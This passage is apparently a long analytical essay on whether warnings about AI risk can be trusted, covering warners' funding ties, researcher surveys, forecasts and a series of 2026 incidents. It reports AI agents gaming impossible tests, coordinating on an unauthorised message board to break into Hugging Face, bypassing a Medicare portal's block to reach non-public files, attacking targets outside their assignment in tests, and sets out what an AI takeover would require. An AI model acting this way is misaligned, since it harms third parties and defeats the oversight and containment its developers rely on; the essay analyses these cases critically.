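People who do not sell AI also warn about it. If they give the same warnings as the founders of AI companies, commercial motives cannot fully explain those warnings. But some of these outsiders have interests of their own, and many share teachers, friends and donors, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

### Warnings older than the companies

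In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* in 1960 that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines than people can, an early version of the idea of recursive self-improvement. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

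None of them had an AI product to sell, so the idea that machines could escape human control did not begin as advertising. They also had no capable system to study, and Good may have got the idea from Turing, with whom he had worked as a wartime codebreaker. Wiener did face a critic whose employer sold computers. Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program had learned to play checkers, answered him in *Science* that a machine has no will and does only what people have told it to do.

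The founders of today's companies also gave warnings before they had products. Elon Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons in August 2014. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in a second part he asked governments to regulate it. The two men and several others founded OpenAI that December, which did not sell access to a language model until 2020. Dario Amodei was working at Google when he and five colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in June 2016. They wrote about accidents, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and deliberately avoided extreme scenarios.

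The founders could still have benefited from fear of AI in another way. In May 2015, Altman e-mailed Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" so that someone other than Google would build it first. The e-mail, which became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is evidence that Altman took the danger seriously in private, but the danger also gave him a reason to start a laboratory.

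### Scientists outside the laboratories

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, told Channel 4 News in November that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. He compared the July attack on Hugging Face to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and expects one comparable to Chernobyl to follow. He was glad that Anthropic warns of the dangers, but he was unconvinced by its argument for continuing to develop AI in case China gets there first. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that trying to build superintelligence is like playing Russian roulette.

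Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely. He had earlier sold a company to Google and invested in Cohere, which develops language models. If he still has money in AI, the slowdown he wants would probably cost him some of it.

Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, have a different kind of interest, because their organisations have received grants. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, gave Russell's research centre about $5.6 million when it opened in 2016. The grant-maker's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, have supported LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio started in 2025 to develop safer AI. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. These grants give Russell and Bengio some reason to keep describing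 the danger as serious. But the grants did not start Russell's concern, because a textbook he and Peter Norvig published in 1995 already discussed what would happen if AI succeeded.

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which about a hundred experts write with advisers nominated by some 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Its first full edition, in January 2025, said experts disagree about loss of control. Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think its severity warrants attention. This supports Hinton much less than a unanimous warning would, but it is more credible because people who disagree accepted it as a fair account.

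In May 2023, Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement, along with Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, objected that the statement put a hypothetical danger beside ones that already affect millions of people. Her objection concerns the evidence for the danger, so the independence of some signatories does not answer it.

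### Resignations and the employee letter

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk about $1.7 million, which he said was most of his family's wealth. After the press exposed the agreements that May, OpenAI dropped the threat and he kept the shares. He could not have counted on that when he refused, so his refusal is a strong sign that he was sincere. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that depends on public interest in AI's dangers, which makes his later warnings somewhat less surprising.

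Jacob Coxon says he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep (Mills, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked for three years. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that in November he called them "blood money", said that he liked money, and a few days later promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations. If he keeps that promise, he will have no shares in either company and so could not profit as a shareholder from making them sound powerful.

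He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label "whistleblower" because he was only repeating in public what researchers discuss privately. Two researchers who still work at Anthropic confirmed that these private discussions take place. The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* reports that Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and that Samuel Marks said senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones.

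This is good evidence that the staff's fear is real, but weaker evidence that it is justified. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. Some resignation letters are also too vague to check. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* could not identify from his farewell letter what worried Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research.

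Coxon's critics doubt his independence. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) cites a commentator who claims that Coxon spent less than two months at Anthropic, based partly on a conference photograph. If so, he knew less about the company than he seemed to. He would still have left before his shares vested, though, and nobody disputes his years at OpenAI.

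Townhall also says he received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* and Good Ventures' entry of the same name both record a programme worth about $4.8 million that is probably the source, but neither names a recipient, so the scholarship is plausible but unconfirmed. It would have been about 0.4 percent of the programme, and he still spent the next three years building models. He had already read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, at school, so the money did not introduce him to the idea.

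The objection about publicity is stronger. When the Fox News host Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on going public, he said, "Not at all." The news site Pirate Wires later found an e-mail in which a communications firm, DEY, tried to book him for an interview on September 9, the day after he announced his resignation. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that neither Coxon nor the firm immediately commented, and that Pirate Wires did not dispute his claims about AI. Coxon told Hindustan Times that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. If Pirate Wires is right, his answer to Baier was misleading. That would be a reason for more caution about what he says about himself, including his account of the shares he gave up, but not about the statements by Hubinger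 and Marks, which do not depend on his word.

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July gave up much less. Amodei signed it too, so his staff risked little by signing. Signing probably took more courage at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg opposes a broad slowdown. The letter asked only for tools to make a slowdown possible. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely could also want those tools, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many employees expect a catastrophe. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile account, points out that two nonprofits helped to organise the letter. One of them, Encode AI, gets money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Tallinn's donations. Organisers can draw attention to a letter, but more than 1,200 employees still had to decide to sign it.

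### What researchers say in surveys

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts conducted the largest survey of AI researchers, described in "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024). The group invited people who had published at six leading venues the year before. Of the 18,459 with working e-mail addresses, 2,778 responded, or 15 percent. Different respondents saw different versions of the question about extinction.

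The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts on various global risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. They made forecasts and then spent months trying to persuade each other. FRI recruited the participants instead of drawing a sample, so the tournament has no comparable response rate.

| Group | Event | Median probability |
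|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI Impacts respondents | The same outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| AI Impacts respondents | Human inability to control future AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| FRI's AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| FRI's superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

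Failure to control AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome in the first row, so it cannot be more likely than that outcome, yet respondents gave it twice the probability. Their answers evidently depend too much on wording for 5 percent to count as a measurement. They also disagreed widely. Depending on the version of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, although about two-thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

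People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by revealing little about the questions in advance. Even on the extreme assumption that every researcher who did not respond would have given less than 10 percent, about 6 to 8 percent of all those invited would have given at least 10 percent (0.15 × 38 and 0.15 × 51). Serious concern would then be a minority view, but not one confined to people who sell AI.

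FRI's experts were less typical. About four in ten had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with fewer than one in ten superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give money and time, and considers AI risk a priority. But the superforecasters have a poor record on AI. They gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. FRI found no clear relationship between accuracy on short-range questions and concern about extinction, so readers cannot use the participants' records to decide which group to believe.

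### Researchers who disagree

Yann LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher and later shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He considers the fear of extinction baseless. He thinks that language models understand too little about the physical world to become superintelligent, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded a company that develops a different kind of AI, so he gains if people believe that language models are a dead end. His disagreement with Hinton still shows that people with very similar training can reach opposite conclusions.

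Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have less to gain commercially. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by limiting what systems may do and monitoring them. In a 2024 essay, "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", they objected to probabilities like those in the table. They argued that forecasters of human extinction by AI have neither past cases nor an accepted theory to work from, and so can only report a feeling as a number. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics.

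This is a good reason not to base a law on a 5 percent estimate, but it applies equally to a claim that the probability is close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions that would concentrate AI in a few companies, but they want governments to monitor AI's risks and failures. They are therefore closer to supporters of incident reporting than to people who reject every new duty.

### Donors who invested in Anthropic

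David Sacks calls the groups connected with effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Many of the connections are real. Amodei was prominent in the movement early on but now distances himself from it. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic.

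Critics sometimes get details wrong. Townhall says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Anthropic's May 2021 announcement confirms Wilcox's account that Tallinn led it and lists Moskovitz among the other investors. The same donors also pay for information that both sides use. Epoch AI, whose index supplied one of the main measures of America's lead over China, lists Coefficient Giving among its funders in *Support us*. It also takes money from AI companies such as Google.

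Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* quotes Moskovitz's answer: "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." This addresses personal enrichment, but a higher share price could still give his foundation more to spend on safety groups. The strict rules some of those groups want could also lower the price. Tallinn has conceded that it is fair to ask why someone worried about AI invests in it, but he says AI would have developed about as fast without him.

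The most specific accusation concerns METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models and helped to investigate the July attack. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Townhall. The writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR's funding ultimately relies on Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. Protos reported this claim without verifying it, and cited a Forbes estimate that the donated holding was at most 0.8 percent of Anthropic, or $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not literally gone to his organization.

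METR's published donor list does not include Moskovitz, Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. It includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which confirms the link to Tallinn, and some pooled funds whose original donors outsiders cannot identify. The list is incomplete, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Bass's claim therefore remains unproven. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, though the companies let it use their models for free. Its founder, elizabethbarnes, writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has not accepted payment from frontier laboratories for evaluations.

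Sacks's claim about the staff is better supported. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August. METR's founder argues that it has to hire people who might otherwise work for the laboratories, because evaluating the laboratories' safety claims requires the same expertise.

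SE Gyges also objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, which seems the more serious problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) answers part of the criticism by saying that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and that METR, which now has access like an employee's, will publish its results. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm that has its own commercial tie to Anthropic because it helps clients use Claude. A law could make such evaluations more independent by guaranteeing access and letting someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

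### Why agreement can count for less

Donors can make experts' views more uniform without anyone lying. Suppose 20 out of 100 researchers think AI could cause extinction, and a foundation pays those 20 to study the subject. Everyone in the new field agrees, but their agreement is no more evidence than the original 20 out of 100 was.

Shared training can have a similar effect, because students who learn the same arguments from the same books are more likely to make the same mistakes. Bloomberg's *Meta Billionaire Cash Woos College Kids to Movement SBF Embraced* (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy allocated about $5.9 million to organisers of university effective altruism groups between 2022 and 2024, while the number of groups rose from about 150 to 250.

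Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler calculated how much this matters in "Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources" (1985). If *n* people are equally accurate, and the correlation between their errors is *r* (0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical), their average is worth as much as that of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent people. If *r* is 0.2, the 1,200 employees who signed the July letter are worth about five independent judges, and another thousand signatures would add almost nothing. Nobody has measured *r* for AI researchers. It is presumably lower among the AI Impacts respondents, who work in many countries, than among people who share an office in Berkeley. The same discount applies to investors who own shares in the same start-ups and oppose AI rules on the same podcast.

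### The "misanthropic statement"

Effective altruists told Khaleej Times that their movement has no leader and that its members interpret its values differently. The dispute over Anthropic's share offering supports that description. On November 18, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, published a "MisAnthropic Statement", according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also say the company weakened its safety promises and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The National counted at least 80 signatories and received no immediate reply from Anthropic.

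Critics such as Sacks use similar words to mean that Anthropic wants rules that hurt its competitors. The Center instead accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken bills in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Anthropic's July 2024 letter on California's SB 1047 supports this accusation. In it, the company asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After amendments, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The changes Anthropic requested would have lightened the burden on every large developer, so they look more like an attempt to avoid regulation than to shut out smaller rivals.

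The statement's signatories disagree about whether AI could cause extinction. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, believes it could. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long dismissed such fears, and Guillaume Verdon wants AI development to go faster. Some signatories also have ties to Anthropic's competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, became an adviser to xAI in 2023.

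The Center for AI Safety has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, and Tallinn helped to found Tegmark's institute. But Tegmark urged people to think twice before buying Anthropic's shares, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's early investors gave money to these groups to raise the value of their shares.

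## Whether the predicted dangers have appeared

If a warning sets a deadline, anyone can check it against what happened, whatever the person who gave it stood to gain. But many warnings set no deadline. In 2016, Dario Amodei and his co-authors described "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents did almost exactly that. The 2016 paper deserves some credit, but because it set no deadline, nothing could have proved it wrong.

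The warnings in this table are specific enough to check, or nearly so.

| Who warned, and when | What could happen | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | People misuse the full GPT-2 model, for example to write fake news or spam | None | OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 |
| Amodei, July 2023 | AI supplies the missing steps for large biological attacks | July 2025 to July 2026 | No publicly known attack; one trial, with models from the start of this period, found no clear help for novices |
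| *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, April 2025 | AI helps a leading company make algorithmic progress 50 percent faster | Early 2026 | Probably about right, judging by METR's estimate for Anthropic |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI eliminates half of entry-level office jobs and raises unemployment to 10–20 percent | May 2026 to May 2030 | Has not happened; still open |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of agents becomes able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 | Open |
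| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | September 2036 | Open |
| Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Humanity loses control of its future | February to November 2027 | Open |

Most of these people said only that something could happen, so it is hard to judge how accurate they were. If Amodei gives a danger a 25 percent chance and it never appears, that doesn't show he was wrong, just as a dry day doesn't show that a forecaster was wrong to give a 25 percent chance of rain. Judging him fairly would take dozens of such forecasts, and the deadlines for the most alarming ones have not passed.

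### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking problems, some of which it had accidentally made impossible. The agents found a trick that earned a passing score, then wrongly concluded that the grading system would fail them for cheating. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. But according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined an attack that broke into the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the grading system worked.

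Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, so we don't have to rely on OpenAI to know that it happened. The evidence about how the agents behaved depends more on OpenAI, which holds the logs. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that OpenAI let two METR researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, study the logs at its offices for six days.

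OpenAI also limited the watchdogs' review to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The agents had been breaking into systems for two months and had got into a cluster of OpenAI's own computers. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, thinks that intrusion probably matters more than the attack for judging how serious the incident was. OpenAI's own report covers the full two months, but in less depth.

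The logs were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them as saying they noticed no lies in its analysis but were "not confident we would have detected it". METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the agents' own reasoning often swayed the analysis. The counts of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than the explanations of why the agents acted as they did. Some agents gave up their scores to get information for the others. They described this as sacrifice for the swarm, but language models learn such phrases from human writing, so the description may not reflect why they did it.

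### The Australian portal and the British tests

On June 18, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and reached non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, which makes this case harder to explain than the one in July, when a sceptic could say that OpenAI asked its agents to hack and they merely did so in the wrong place.

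The damage was small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that the company had found no evidence it accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he did not believe the agent had reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

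The Australian government first heard of the breach from OpenAI on September 10, 84 days after it happened. The government confirmed the breach and began a forensic investigation with help from its electronic intelligence agency. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, and that the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had not detected the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later described e-mails and texts that showed delays in Canberra too.

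Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The report relies on Anthropic's account, so outside confirmation is weaker than for the Hugging Face attack.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested whether newer models are more likely to carry out attacks that nobody requested. It put a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The model completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

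This comparison doesn't depend on OpenAI's account of its own models, though the institute needed OpenAI's cooperation to run it. The institute ran it without one important safeguard, so it is weak evidence of how often customers will see such behaviour. The increase could mean that Astra starts more unauthorised attacks or that it finishes more of those it starts. The first would be a failure to control the model and the second a gain in skill, but both make an accident worse.

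Nobody knows how many other incidents have occurred. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told The New York Times that he believed the July attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, because reporting is voluntary. The public record therefore contains the incidents that companies chose to disclose or victims noticed.

### Warnings that have not come true

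OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 over concerns about misuse and released larger versions in stages. That summer, two recent graduates built a copy of the full model, and in November OpenAI released its own, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Precautions do not explain why the predicted harm failed to appear, because anyone has been able to download the full model since 2019. Machine-written spam, a kind of harm OpenAI had predicted, did become common later, with much better models. OpenAI was wrong to think GPT-2 might be good enough to cause much of it.

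Amodei's biological warning is harder to judge. He told senators in July 2023 that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks. The best direct test is "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

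The percentages correspond to about four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the success rate, the trial would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. Participants with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain this. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent biologists, but weak evidence about a small benefit, about trained scientists or about the models of late 2026, which nobody seems to have tested in this way.

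The absence of a known attack doesn't refute Amodei either, because AI companies block many dangerous biological questions and few people want to carry out such an attack. But the period he gave has ended without the danger he described becoming visible, so his later warnings deserve a little less weight.

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10 percent or more within one to five years. The clearest recent data come from a study of payroll records by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, updated in August 2026. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than that of their peers. But the update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", does not show job losses on the scale Amodei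 warned of.

A gap of 19 percent also doesn't mean AI destroyed 19 percent of the jobs. If employment in less exposed jobs grew by 10 percent while employment in exposed jobs fell by 11 percent, the gap would be 19 percent (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Some of the fall could have other causes, such as high interest rates or too much hiring in earlier years. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so it hasn't failed, and the data at least fit the direction he predicted.

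### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

Most of the open warnings assume that AI progress will speed up as AI does more of the research. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic checking whether this is happening and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

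On the main measurement, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic would have improved its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help (1 + 0.2 × 0.9).

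Anthropic's staff made much larger claims. Their average estimate in informal polls was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity is different from a company's progress. It also found that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

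The estimate has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that AI may not have improved as quickly on other tasks. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year's progress look faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary, reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team.

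METR's better-known measure, the length of tasks that a model can complete, is even noisier. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that its confidence interval for one Anthropic model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the group of people METR timed on them was too small and unrepresentative. METR's staff accept part of this. A later study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that the models are also getting harder to measure.

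The biggest problem is that outsiders can't check much of the November report. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called the information commercially sensitive, so Anthropic has a business reason for the redactions as well as the safety reason it gives. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let legislators check it without giving it to competitors.

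thezvi also notes that the finding surprised many people who already worry about AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped to investigate the July attack, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who warn about AI can therefore underestimate it too. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts five months earlier, partly because of METR's report, and now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027, according to The Business Times. That forecast is only as good as the estimates behind it, and the estimates are very uncertain.

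### Whether companies stage or exaggerate incidents

A company that profits from fear would have a reason to invent a frightening incident or exaggerate a real one. But it is hard to believe that OpenAI staged the two best-documented cases. It would have had to attack another company, which could sue it, and a foreign government, which has its own investigators. It would then have had to let Hugging Face announce the first attack without mentioning OpenAI, and keep quiet about the second for 84 days.

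The incidents also harmed OpenAI. Agents exposed some of its internal data to the public internet, the company paused parts of its training, and several states cited its agents in lawsuits. The L.A. Times reports that OpenAI postponed its share offering because of safety concerns. It may have had other reasons for postponing, but a publicity campaign would be unlikely to produce these results.

Exaggeration is more plausible, since companies and researchers choose how to describe what happened. OpenAI called the July attack the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". A METR employee who had not worked on the investigation described the agents as a "complex mini-society". Phrases like these make the models sound impressive, and readers can ignore them without doubting that the break-in happened.

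In several documented cases, though, the companies said less than they knew. OpenAI restricted what the investigators could examine. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its private version of the same report that the speedup could plausibly exceed 2. It also said there that its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. The public statement was therefore not false, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic was.

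In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting a missing survey answer as a "no" in an earlier report and for giving too little evidence there for its claim that the risk was very low.

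These cases are evidence against the idea that Anthropic exaggerates whenever it can. It could still be acting out of self-interest, because a company can gain from alarm about AI in general and from reassurance about its own models. The cases also suggest that Anthropic's public risk reports need outside checking at least as much as its founders' essays do.

### From a break-in to extinction

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the July attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". No scale exists for measuring that distance, so it is more useful to compare what has happened with what a takeover would require.

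| What an AI takeover would require | Evidence from the incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Acting without permission | Shown several times |
| Coordinating and hiding evidence | Shown in July |
| Avoiding discovery for long enough | Partly shown; OpenAI missed some of its agents' activity for two months |
| Continuing after people try to stop it | Not shown |
| Gaining enough machines, money or weapons to overpower people | Not shown |
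| Pursuing an aim at the cost of human survival | Not shown; the July agents pursued a test score |

The incidents show that agents from a leading developer act without permission and that the developer's containment was weak. The lower half of the table remains inference. It has some basis, since an agent pursuing almost any aim might do better if nobody could switch it off, but no incident has tested it.

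The incidents do not settle the argument, because two people could agree about every fact of the July attack and still differ widely on the chance of a takeover. As an invented example, suppose one person gives each of the six requirements a 50 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones are met. The chance of a takeover is then about 1.6 percent. If the incidents make the first three certain, it rises to 12.5 percent. A second person who also treats the first three as certain, but gives each of the last three only a 10 percent chance, would get 0.1 percent, or 1/125 of the first person's estimate.

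Most of the proposed laws target disasters much smaller than extinction. No public account of the Hugging Face or Medicare breach describes harm even close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe. But agents could cause $1 billion of damage without having any goal that threatens human survival, for example by disabling a hospital network while trying to finish an ordinary task. This could happen if agents acted much as they already have, but with a more vulnerable target and worse luck.

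Amodei's forecast about the internet falls between these two levels of harm. He predicted only that by September 2027 a swarm might be capable of taking over the internet, so if no takeover happens, he could still say that one was possible. A simulation like the British institute's could test that claim if the institute and Amodei agreed in advance on what would count as a takeover.

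## Earlier cases of companies that sought rules or warned of danger

Companies in other industries warned of danger or asked for regulation long before AI developers did, and the outcomes of those cases are now known. AT&T warned that other firms' equipment would harm the telephone network. DuPont backed a treaty restricting chemicals it made, Philip Morris backed a tobacco law, and the large airlines defended an agency that decided who could compete with them.

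### AT&T and the telephone network

For decades AT&T barred its customers from connecting equipment it had not supplied to the telephone network. It said other devices could damage the service, and it cut off people who used them. The ban even covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to give the speaker privacy. In 1956 a federal appeals court ruled for the Hush-A-Phone, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

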